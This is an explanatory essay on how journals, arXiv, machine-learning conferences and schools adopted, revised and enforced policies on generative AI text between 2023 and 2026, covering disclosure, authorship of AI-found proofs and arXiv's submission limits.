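| 31 January | JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal | Preferably leave it out; otherwise describe it and name the tool, version and maker |
| 13 February | Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) | Name the tool and explain its use in the methods section |
| May | International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) | Disclose the use in both the cover letter and the paper |

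JAMA's position was similar to Science's, but it did not treat a generated passage as misconduct if the author disclosed it. WAME revised its advice at the end of May and began asking authors for their prompts, the instructions they had typed.

COPE's statement spread most widely. COPE argued from accountability in the most legal terms, saying that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Journals could adopt the text unchanged, and a Ukrainian university journal reprinted it as its own policy, titled *Generative AI Policy*. Three years later, most publishers still followed COPE on authorship, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

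### Science reverses its ban

Science dropped its ban on 16 November 2023, less than ten months after announcing it. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), the new rules let authors use AI to help write a paper if they noted it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. Editors could reject a manuscript if they thought the authors had used AI inappropriately. AI-generated images and other multimedia still needed an editor's permission, which Science expected to give mainly for papers about AI.

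Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained the change in a commentary. They had taken "a very restrictive stance" at first while they waited to see how scientists reacted and what the community would accept. Since then the ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors had changed their policies, and Science's new rules reflected those changes.

By the editors' own account, the ban was an improvised, strict position to hold while they listened. They did not say that ChatGPT had become more accurate or that the ban had failed. They also did not retract the claim that generated text is plagiarism, although the January version of that claim is hard to reconcile with a rule that accepts such text with an acknowledgement. They had a practical reason to follow the other journals. Scientists usually send a paper that Science rejects to another journal, where generated text that was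 misconduct at Science would have been acceptable with a line in the acknowledgements.

Asking for the full prompt made sense in 2023, when an author might paste a paragraph into ChatGPT and ask for a clearer one. It works badly for a long collaboration, where the "prompt" may be several hundred messages. According to Manusights' *Science AI Policy*, by October 2026 Science had tied disclosure to the kind of use, and authors were to report drafting and translation in the acknowledgements.

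### Manuscripts under review

In the same November rules, Science barred reviewers from using AI at all because it "could breach the confidentiality of the manuscript", a concern separate from accountability. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot sends someone else's confidential, unpublished results to the company that runs it, while an author who pastes in her own draft gives away only her own work. Roger Colbran and fellow editors of the Journal of Biological Chemistry had raised the same worry that summer about any information people give to these systems, according to *Journal editors weigh in on AI in science publishing* (2023).

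Confidentiality justifies a narrower rule than the one Science made, because a model running on the reviewer's own computer, or on a system the journal controls, sends nothing to an outside company. Many editors would surely object to that too, and their real reason, which Science's rules did not give, is that they want the expert judgement they asked for.

### How many authors disclose

Disclosure had become the standard rule by January 2025. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the policies that 5,114 journals had that month, all from the most-cited quarter of their fields. Authors had to disclose AI use at 3,556 of them, while 1,529 had no policy on it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy. The main publishers still agreed in November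 2026, according to a guide that MIT Comm Lab (2023) keeps up to date.

To find out whether authors obey the rules, researchers first have to estimate how many use the tools, usually by counting words that chatbots favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a word appeared in 2% of papers before ChatGPT and appears in 12% now. If nothing else had changed, chatbots would account for the extra 10 points. But scientific prose also changes for other reasons, and nobody can observe how often scientists would have used the word in 2025 without language models. That frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022", according to a 2026 study of astronomy papers. Every estimate therefore depends on a model of what would have happened without chatbots, and the method reveals little about any single paper.

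The estimates are still high. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) found an excess of chatbot vocabulary in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. Authors were about twice as likely to have used a model for a paragraph in the discussion section (68%) as for one in the methods section (32%), perhaps because they want more help with argument and phrasing than with describing their laboratory work. The astronomy study estimated that more than half of recent papers were written with a model's help.

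He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Even then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), a journal editor, writes that astronomers who do declare AI use also tend to understate how much they used.

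He and Bu also studied 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that generated text grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. They conclude that the policies have failed to restrain AI use, but almost none of the policies were meant to. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% expressly allowed AI for writing and editing, so there was no reason to expect less of it there. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some may have done so after most of the papers in the sample had come out. In addition, many scientists finish a draft before they know which journal's policy will apply to it.

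Whether the policies produce disclosure is a fairer test, and the journals seem to do worse on it. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. If those journals also published about 70% of all the papers, authors whose journal required disclosure were no more likely to disclose than other authors.

Some authors have innocent reasons for not disclosing AI use. He and Bu could not distinguish paragraphs a chatbot wrote from paragraphs whose grammar it corrected, and authors may reasonably think that grammar correction needs no mention. Authors may also keep quiet because they expect reviewers to think less of a paper that admits to AI help. They run little risk in doing so as long as editors can't identify generated text in a single paper.

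The share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. For biology preprints, Abrishami gives a share of 17% in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*.

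Journal policies hardly changed during the four months of the sixfold rise, so they can't explain it, but the models did change. In May OpenAI published an AI proof about a famous problem of Paul Erdős, and an author whose key lemma came from a model has more to disclose than one who used it to polish the introduction. Perhaps disclosure had also become less embarrassing. Some mathematicians were pressing colleagues directly. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking every new paper in two arXiv categories for an AI statement during a week in September, with the aim of writing politely to authors about their duty to report their methods.

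Kretschmer, a computer scientist in Texas, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026). His essay includes a disclosure of its own, which reports that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, to recall words he could only define, and to help with the bibliography. It is a few lines long and more informative than a list of prompts would be.

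### Who signs a proof that a machine found

In 2023 the editors were thinking of a chatbot that helped with the writing, and denying it credit harmed no one. But readers use the names on a paper to know both whom to blame for mistakes and whom to credit for the discovery. The argument that an author must be accountable covers only the blame. When a program finds the result, the people who can take the blame may not be the ones who made the discovery.

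*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a workaround that four theoretical physicists tried in February 2026. They had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively for a paper, and when they posted it they added Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as an author "on behalf of" the model. Weil formally satisfies the 2023 rules, which did not foresee authors by proxy, because he can sign a licence and answer an editor's letter.

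That May, OpenAI went further and listed only "OpenAI" as the author of the Erdős proof. When a post on Computational Complexity named the staff who had prompted the model and checked its proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved it and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel". *Authorship in the AI Age* agreed with him about the Erdős paper but expected later papers to cause trouble.

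COPE's reasons do not exclude a company such as OpenAI, which is a legal entity that can hold copyright, grant licences and declare an interest. Some publishers are stricter. The Association for Computing Machinery requires each author to be "an identifiable human being" and does not permit collective authorship, according to the policy quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*. Bubeck's point about fairness does not force anyone to use a company name. Particle physicists faced the same difficulty decades ago and solved it with very long author lists. According to *Mathematics is not rational really*, the team behind one detector decided in 1988, years before it had measured anything, that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author and that the engineers would join them on the first paper.

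On 2 June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It aims to protect the principle that every result has particular authors, who get credit for finding it and must answer for its correctness. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists the declaration's recommendations to researchers, which include disclosing tools, retaining responsibility for correctness and affirming "the humanity of authorship". The Oxford mathematician András Juhász has a different emphasis. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

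The companies have not followed the declaration. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that there was an argument over who deserved the credit, given the long research programme that had made it possible. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signed papers as a company, while Anthropic listed its model Claude as the author. The journals had all refused to accept AI authors in 2023.

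It could do so because authorship rules bind people who want an editor to accept their work, and it did not need a journal. Anthropic and OpenAI released rival proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which quantities a computer can calculate quickly, and each posted its paper in its own online repository, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Both proofs also came with versions that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. This partly weakens the argument from accountability, because readers no longer have to trust anyone that each step follows. But somebody must still make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one the paper announces, and the Leiden signatories warn that translating between the two is the difficult part. They also warn that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. A mathematician whose idea Claude uses without credit will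 have to complain to someone at Anthropic.

The journals may also have to decide whether their authors can cite such a proof. In its rules of November 2023, Science told authors not to cite sources that AI tools had written "in whole or in part". Taken literally, that would bar Science papers from citing any paper with Claude as its author, even if Lean had checked every line of its proof.

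## January 2023: arXiv asks for disclosure and machine-learning conferences restrict generated text

On 31 January 2023, five days after Science announced its ban, arXiv told scientists that they could use ChatGPT as long as they reported it. That same month the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned generated text, although its participants knew far more about language models than most journal editors did. ICML's rule covered one year. arXiv has kept its policy and, between October 2025 and October 2026, added four more rules, none of which requires a moderator to decide whether a program wrote a paper.

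### What a preprint server checks

arXiv posts papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields before any journal has reviewed them. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They decide whether a submission is in the right category, whether the authors have prepared it with care, and whether researchers in the field would want to read it. They can decline a paper that has nothing original in it, but they do not referee it or send the authors comments.

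Paul Ginsparg, who built arXiv in 1991, calls arXiv's moderation "career review" rather than peer review (Singh 2025). An experienced moderator glanced at a paper for signs that its author knew the field. A manuscript claiming that Einstein was wrong would fail if its author seemed unaware of why physicists think otherwise. A glance was enough because the moderator usually knew the research community and its ongoing debates, and often knew the authors.

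arXiv doesn't promise that its papers are correct and leaves readers to judge them, so it has less reason than a journal to care how they were written. In January 2023, it could help readers by telling them which tools the authors had used and making sure that someone took responsibility for the result.

### The three clauses

arXiv's policy opens by conceding that opinion on these tools varied and was still changing, and that they produce helpful results as well as misleading ones. Three clauses follow.

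The first requires authors to report "any significant use of sophisticated tools". arXiv already asked this for instruments and software, and it now added programs that generate text. Authors are to follow their subject's standards for describing methods. This treats a chatbot like a telescope or a statistics package, which makes sense if it classified the data but less so if it drafted the introduction, because no field's standards for methods had ever covered who did that. arXiv did not define "significant".

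The second clause makes each author individually and fully responsible for the whole paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". arXiv specified that this covers plagiarised or biased passages, mistakes and incorrect references. Holding each author individually responsible is stricter than the practice at many journals. The clause read like a reminder in 2023, but arXiv began suspending people under it three years later.

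The third clause prohibits listing a language tool as an author, for much the same accountability reasons as the journals' rules. Authors are to report the tool under the first clause instead.

arXiv mostly applied rules it already had, and it did not need a detector for generated text to do so. The policy did not reduce its moderators' work, but this mattered little while the number of papers was rising slowly.

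### ICML's one-year ban

Much of the important work in machine learning appears at peer-reviewed conferences. The 2023 call for papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited text generated by large language models such as ChatGPT, unless the text was part of an experiment that the paper analysed. Researchers who study language models needed this exception so that they could quote the models' output.

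ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* explained the sentence after many prospective authors asked what it meant. It listed unanswered questions, such as whether generated text is new or derived from existing work, and whether it belongs to the user, the developer or the people whose writing trained the model. The answers would affect reviewing and therefore careers, and the organisers had had less than two months to think about ChatGPT. They decided to be conservative, limited the ban to 2023 and promised to revisit it. They were open about improvising, but it is less clear why unsettled ownership called for a ban. Getty had the same worry about images, but unlike Getty, ICML has no customers to protect from legal claims.

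The original sentence, read literally, also covered a paragraph whose grammar ChatGPT had corrected. The organisers now said they had meant text "produced entirely" by a model, and that authors could use a model for light editing, as they would use Grammarly.

That helped people who write in English as a second language, though some of them were still unsure what was allowed. A researcher might draft a paragraph in Korean and have ChatGPT translate it. The organisers mentioned machine translation among the aids that many authors use, so they would probably have accepted this, even though every English word came from a model. A native speaker might give ChatGPT five bullet points, get a page back and rewrite a third of it. That page isn't "produced entirely" by a model either, but it is much closer to what worried the organisers.

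People had also pointed out that nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a passage, and the organisers agreed. They planned no automatic screening and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a significant concern, using their procedure for plagiarism. But that procedure requires a source to compare with the paper, and generated text often has none. In practice the ban relied on authors' honesty as much as arXiv's disclosure rule did, and it gave honest authors no way to use the tool.

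### ACL's graded cases

The organisers of the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) wrote that these tools "come from our own field" and that their members were best placed to see the problems. They added a question about writing assistants to a checklist that every author already had to complete, rather than copying ICML's ban. Reviewers would see the answer and could refer a paper for ethics review, but the answer would not lead to automatic rejection. If ACL accepted the paper, it would publish the answer as an appendix.

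The organisers then went through the cases that people had been arguing about on social media:

| What the model did | What ACL asked of the authors |
|---|---|
| Polished or paraphrased the authors' own text | No disclosure |
| Completed short phrases, like a predictive keyboard | No disclosure |
| Found relevant literature | Read the works and cite them accurately |
| Described widely known concepts | Say where the text is, and convince reviewers that it is accurate and properly cited |
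| Suggested ideas that the authors then developed | Acknowledge the model, and look for the people the ideas came from |
| Supplied both new ideas and the text | Preferably avoid this; otherwise persuade reviewers to allow it |

The more the model contributes, the more the authors have to prove. This rule is better for authors than ICML's because it answers the questions they have when writing. It is not perfectly consistent, since the checklist question covers tools used "in any way", yet authors need not mention help with language.

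ACL also warned authors who are not fluent in English that a model asked to improve a sentence may change its meaning. It advised those who couldn't notice the change to use simpler, correct English instead.

The last row is based on an argument about credit. ACL reasoned that whoever supplies both the ideas and the text is a co-author, and that a model cannot be one, so a paper written this way would have a contributor that nobody could properly name. A rule based only on accountability would have allowed such a paper. ACL also guessed that any new idea from a model had most likely come from other people's work, which was reasonable in early 2023. By 2026, models were finding original proofs, and the use that ACL had discouraged was producing some of the most discussed papers in mathematics.

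Another reason ACL's organisers gave for asking was that reviewers donate their time and may want assurance that they don't have to check for a model's errors as well. arXiv's moderators soon had the same complaint.

### When one look stopped working

Ginsparg told Singh that during a hike in the Adirondacks, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting the paper to arXiv. When his son asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot recommended registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated one as a sign of credibility.

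A paper like that passes a moderator's single look, because the moderator would notice the missing steps only by trying to follow the argument. arXiv's rejection rate had been low and stable but climbed sharply from 2023. According to Ginsparg's analysis, the increase came mainly from new submitters rather than from established authors who had lowered their standards.

Monthly submissions to arXiv also rose, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's own account of its latest rule. Singh gives 26,000 for September 2025, so almost three-quarters of the increase since September 2024 came after September 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other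 categories roughly doubled (闻乐, 2026).

Some of the extra papers are surely good, since the same tools speed up real research. But a moderator has to open a paper to find out, and fraud has become very quick. 闻乐 recalls that Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human-computer interaction, used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never performed.

### Restricting kinds of paper and kinds of author

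arXiv first restricted the papers that are easiest to generate. On 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would take review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results, according to a passage of the announcement that HKUST Library quotes. Many of the reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies", in a phrase of arXiv's that 404 Media reported.

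arXiv maintained that the rule was not new. It had never officially accepted these kinds of paper, and moderators had let them in at their discretion, as The Decoder explains. For authors the change was real enough. They now had to wait for the peer review that a preprint server exists to let them skip. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety, objected that reviews and position papers come disproportionately from young people and from people without much computing power or an experienced institution behind them, in a critique that MEXC quotes. Somebody who cannot afford to train a model can still write a good survey of other people's models.

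SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, received record submissions, many of them generated. It stopped taking papers about AI for 90 days, presumably because the generated papers tended to be on that subject. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and for empirical research on AI in society.

arXiv's next rule concerned people. Since 21 January 2026, someone posting to arXiv for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, where previously an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the aim was to hold back a rising tide of fraudulent submissions. According to Library Learning Space (2026), he said that AI had generated a large fraction of them, and that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very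 junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

An endorser should know the author or look at the paper, but does not have to check that the work is right. Endorsement partly restores the condition that the one look depended on, that somebody in the field knew who the author was. It also moves some work from moderators to endorsers, who are volunteers too, and favours people who already know a scientist. A student with a supervisor can get an endorsement in an afternoon, but people outside universities, who generally needed an endorser even before January, have a harder time. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability, asking for an accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account of a single case, but a rule that depends on personal acquaintance will produce more such cases.

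None of this shows hostility to generated text as such. In November 2025 arXiv announced that papers in other languages must come with an English version, which can be a machine translation if it is faithful to the original, Slator reported. Idrissi, who follows the issue from the mathematicians' perspective, calls this "effectively a soft ban on non-English scientific publishing". ICML's organisers had not made clear whether authors could submit a translation by ChatGPT, but arXiv's rule in effect pushes some authors to use machine translation.

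### "Incontrovertible evidence"

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors who fail to check a model's output. His post, quoted in FlowingData (2026), starts from the second clause of the 2023 policy, which makes each author responsible for everything in the paper. Dietterich wrote that "we can't trust anything in the paper" if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the model wrote. His examples, which 404 Media reproduced, were references to works that do not exist and remarks that the chatbot had addressed to its user, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary and a note that the figures in a table were only illustrative and the author should fill in the real ones.

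The penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv. After that, arXiv will post the author's papers only if a reputable journal or conference has accepted them. According to Particle News, a moderator must document the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal.

Stack Overflow's owner had set a similar standard of proof in May 2023. It made the site's ban nearly unenforceable, because the ban covered all generated text and most generated text contains no obvious slip. arXiv lets authors use a model and punishes only the failure to read the result. A chatbot's remark left in a paper is direct proof of that failure. An invented reference is slightly weaker proof, since researchers have always copied faulty references from one another, but a moderator can look it up without judging the author's prose.

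Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder system to CERN Courier (2026) in July. A suspended author can ask for reinstatement after a year. In some cases arXiv will then ask for peer-reviewed papers first, and it typically drops that condition after three. Co-authors generally share responsibility, so a supervisor can be suspended for a year because a student never looked at the bibliography. Although the 2023 policy makes each author responsible for every line, arXiv would not suspend all the members of a physics collaboration with thousands of authors. It would ask the collaboration to find and punish whoever had posted the paper without clearance, and arXiv might then suspend that person too.

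The larger doubt is whether arXiv can apply the penalty often enough to deter authors. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told the magazine that this implies thousands of offending manuscripts a year on arXiv alone. Staff would have to decide each case and handle the appeals, and if they pursue only a few, authors have little reason to worry. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more hopeful, because she sees the rule as aimed at paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell them to people who want publications. But a paper mill can delete the chatbot's remarks and use software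 to look up every reference, and its papers will then contain no incontrovertible evidence for arXiv to act on.

arXiv also uses an algorithm to find suspect papers. Sigurdsson said that ideas for such tools are plentiful, and that the hard part is testing them and putting them into service, because they soon stop working as models improve and users react.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris explains that before AI there was an obvious limit to how fast a person could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Nobody now knows what a reasonable rate is. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works that out and improves its tools.

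A rejected paper counts toward the two-paper limit because a moderator has spent time on it, but a paper that its submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not. According to 闻乐, the limit covers all categories together and makes no exception for conference deadlines. Since 2024, arXiv has also limited each submitter to three papers in process at once. telescoper (2026) wondered whether revised versions of old papers count. They have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

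arXiv's argument for the cap is about fairness between authors. Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of them were sending large numbers of poor papers and using up the moderators' time, so that other people's work could wait for days or weeks, as Gault (2026) reported. The 2023 policy had asked authors how they made a text. That was useful to readers, but the answer told a moderator nothing about whether the paper was worth posting. A cap protects the moderators' time whether the authors are honest or not. It is also indifferent to quality, and a researcher with three excellent papers in October has to hold one back until November.

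The cap restricts some prolific authors more than others. arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors, so, as telescoper expected, large collaborations can avoid the limit by taking turns. A professor with six students can still post more than a dozen papers a month this way, while a mathematician who works alone can post only two. A cheat with willing friends could do the same, although the endorsement rule makes it harder to create new accounts for the purpose, and arXiv treats adding authors without their knowledge as serious misconduct.

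Avasthi (2026) accepts that arXiv's volunteer moderators are overloaded, but objects that arXiv has set the monthly flow of science by "human bandwidth instead of by how much science is being done". Someone whose software runs analyses overnight may now get from a question to a result in days, and she considers that human science as long as a person chooses the questions and judges the answers. Her post begins by disclosing that she ranted to Claude, had it organise her grievances and then revised the draft where she disagreed, which is roughly the disclosure arXiv's first clause asks for. She is right that the cap will delay some good papers, but without it the moderators' time would still limit what arXiv can post, and the people who submit most would take the largest share of that time.

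Conferences can also require authors to review papers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL's meetings, now requires all authors to register as reviewers or as the people who supervise them. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) said that ACL Rolling Review would reject papers unread if their authors failed to register, and that late reviewers would lose access to the reviews of their own papers. This requirement raises review capacity as the number of authors grows, but it helps much less when the same authors each submit more papers, which is the case arXiv's cap addresses.

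In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous year, submissions had grown by an average of 3.7% a month. The cap may have slowed growth a little, or the difference may be normal monthly variation.

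Even a cap that everyone obeyed might be hard to see in the total. If, hypothetically, 400 people had each sent six papers in September, limiting each of them to two would have removed 1,600 submissions. This is 4% of the total, about as much as one month of growth had been adding.

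## January and February 2023: schools and universities restrict ChatGPT

Schools set essays for practice and assessment, and a chatbot can defeat both purposes even when it produces a good essay. Disclosure, the rule most journals settled on, helps schools less, because a pupil who admits that ChatGPT wrote her essay still hasn't shown that she can write one. Schools did not face the rising number of submissions that troubled Stack Overflow and arXiv, since each pupil still handed in one essay per assignment.

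### Three early bans

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on all its networks and devices in December 2022. It wanted to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. On 3 January 2023 New York City, the largest district, confirmed that it had done the same. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the district's spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about safety and accuracy, and said that quick answers do not build critical thinking. The statement did not mention cheating, which some teachers feared.

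The press called this a ban, and Motherboard wrote that the city had "banned access". David Banks, the city's schools chancellor, later described a milder restriction in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He wrote that the department had put ChatGPT on its "list of restricted websites" along with YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that a school could ask to have it unblocked for staff and students. He counted more than 1,000 news articles about the decision. The early reports were fair enough, though, because both Motherboard and Chalkbeat mentioned the exception. The department had at first described it more narrowly, as one for schools that planned to study the technology behind the chatbot.

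The block covered only the department's own devices and networks. It could keep ChatGPT out of lessons but do little about cheating on essays, because pupils could still open the chatbot on a phone or while doing homework at home. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that the block was counterproductive. He thought schools had trained pupils "to pursue rubric points and not knowledge", and that ChatGPT was a threat only if the points were what mattered.

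Other districts differed on whether to block the site. Chicago and Philadelphia left it open. Baltimore County blocked it on student devices but said it had "not created or changed policy as a result of ChatGPT".

In late January Sciences Po, a university in Paris, announced a rule on ChatGPT in an email from its provost, Sergei Guriev, to all students and staff, and it issued a press release on 27 January. Under the rule, "without transparent referencing, students are forbidden to use the software" for written work or presentations, except for specific course purposes under a course leader's supervision. This was a disclosure rule, so a student who credited ChatGPT with an entire essay would have obeyed it. Reuters reported it under the headline *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism* (2023), which left out the condition about referencing.

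Sciences Po was partly to blame for the headline, because its press release announced "a ban on the use of ChatGPT, and all other AI-based tools" one sentence before giving the condition. Université Paris 1's *University Codes of Conduct in the Use of ChatGPT* reproduces the release and follows it with a short true-or-false quiz, which includes the false statement that Sciences Po forbids ChatGPT under all circumstances. The news agency AFP, in Briefly News' *Top French university bans students from using ChatGPT*, also quoted wording that described the rule as applying "for the moment".

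Sciences Po feared fraud and plagiarism and relied on its existing academic regulations and anti-plagiarism charter. The maximum penalty was exclusion from all of French higher education. Reuters noted that the university did not say how it would detect who had used ChatGPT.

The University of Hong Kong's rule of February 2023 was closest to a real ban. Ian Holliday, its vice-president for teaching and learning, told students by email that they could not use ChatGPT or any other AI tool for classwork, coursework or assessments without their instructor's written permission. The university would treat unauthorized use as potential plagiarism. Holliday called the rule "a temporary measure" and said a long-term policy would take time to draft. CGTN's *University of Hong Kong issues interim ban on ChatGPT, AI-based tools* also described it as temporary.

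Unlike New York's filter, this rule applied to work students did at home. It also allowed teachers who suspected a student to ask for a discussion of the assignment or to set an extra oral or in-class examination. Such a conversation can show that the student doesn't understand the essay, though it can't prove that a program wrote it.

### New York and Hong Kong change their minds

New York's block lasted about four months. In May 2023 Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how generative AI could help students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. He still thought the initial caution had been justified. Since January his staff had talked to technology companies and the city's teachers, some of whom were already using the tools. At a middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were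 right, while teachers tried using it to plan lessons and grade papers.

These examples showed what teachers were doing, but Banks offered no measurements of whether pupils learned more or less. The department had not published any in January either, so neither the block nor its removal was based on evidence about learning.

That October, according to *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023), the district announced an AI Policy Lab to work with about 15 other districts on questions such as privacy and whether pupils could use chatbots for assignments. Keith Krueger, who heads an association of school technology officials, told Klein that few people raised their hands when he asked a group of Californian superintendents and technology staff which of them already had AI policies. Nearly all did when he asked who was considering one.

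The University of Hong Kong lifted its ban in stages. Kong reported in *University of Hong Kong allows staff to use ChatGPT under new guidelines* that staff could use ChatGPT free of charge in a trial from 17 April to 30 June, while students remained barred. The university's Senate endorsed a new policy in June, and on 3 August the university announced that students could use AI tools from September. Holliday said in RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023) that in February "we didn't have all of the policies in place to make it fair", and that the trial had shown that fair use was possible.

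The university then promised free tools for everyone and named AI literacy as a fifth skill for its students, alongside oral, written, visual and digital communication. A year later, Holliday (2024) told colleagues in *Message from Professor Ian Holliday, Vice-President (Teaching & Learning)* that teachers would get unlimited access to ChatGPT, but students only a dollar's worth a month.

### What universities did instead

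In July 2023 the Russell Group, an association of 24 British research universities, published five principles on generative AI. Its members agreed to teach students and staff to use the tools well, train staff to guide students, adapt teaching and assessment while supporting equal access, uphold academic integrity, and share what they learned. Each university still had to decide whether a student could, for example, have ChatGPT outline an essay, and many left that decision to teaching staff.

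By August 2023 the Chinese University of Hong Kong was letting individual staff decide, RTHK reported. Professors at the College of Europe (2025) choose a category of permitted use for each course or assignment, within the college's limits. By default, the college restricts AI in the master's thesis and prohibits it in final exams. At the London School of Economics, Jon Cardoso-Silva chose "full authorised use" for his course from the positions the school offers. Sciences Po has since written *Frequently Asked Questions* for its instructors, including whether they can authorise AI for a written assignment and whether they can prohibit it.

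It makes sense to leave this to instructors because they know how much polished English matters in their courses. It is the point of a writing course but a minor matter in a physics laboratory report. However, a student taking five courses may have to follow five different rules, and using a chatbot to tidy a paragraph can be normal practice in one course and misconduct in another.

Universities also changed how they assessed students. By late January 2023, several American universities had announced plans for fewer take-home assignments and more handwritten essays and oral exams, according to Reuters. The University of Hong Kong's August policy, set out in *HKU introduces new policy to fully integrate GenAI in Teaching and Learning* (2023), suggested exams without devices, oral exams, live presentations and peer assessment, and asked teachers to explain how students should declare AI use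 in coursework. Many universities elsewhere also tried AI detectors such as Turnitin's, and some students were falsely accused as a result.

A supervised exam works even if nobody can recognise generated text, but it takes a lot of staff time. If an oral exam lasts 15 minutes, a course with 200 students needs 50 hours of examining. Supervised exams also can't test whether a student can work on one argument for six weeks, which was much of the purpose of a long essay.

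Many institutions' AI policies don't cover classroom use. ISC Paris, a business school, cites a 2026 survey by CarringtonCrisp and partners of 1,863 respondents in 40 countries. It found that 73% of institutions report having an AI policy, but only 46% of those policies cover classroom use, which implies that about a third of institutions have a policy that does. Compared with Krueger's show of hands in 2023, the survey suggests that AI policies spread rapidly, but Krueger was asking school officials in one American state, so the two results can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

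### New York's second ban

Students began using AI before schools had policies on it. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, notes that 54% of middle and high school students in a nationally representative American survey in 2025 reported using AI for school.

On 24 March 2026 New York City Public Schools (2026) released guidance that sorted uses of AI by risk, using a traffic-light system. It recommended AI to staff for brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of routine messages. It prohibited AI for counselling, monitoring behaviour and grading. Three years earlier, Banks had counted grading among the promising experiments. The department invited comments for 45 days.

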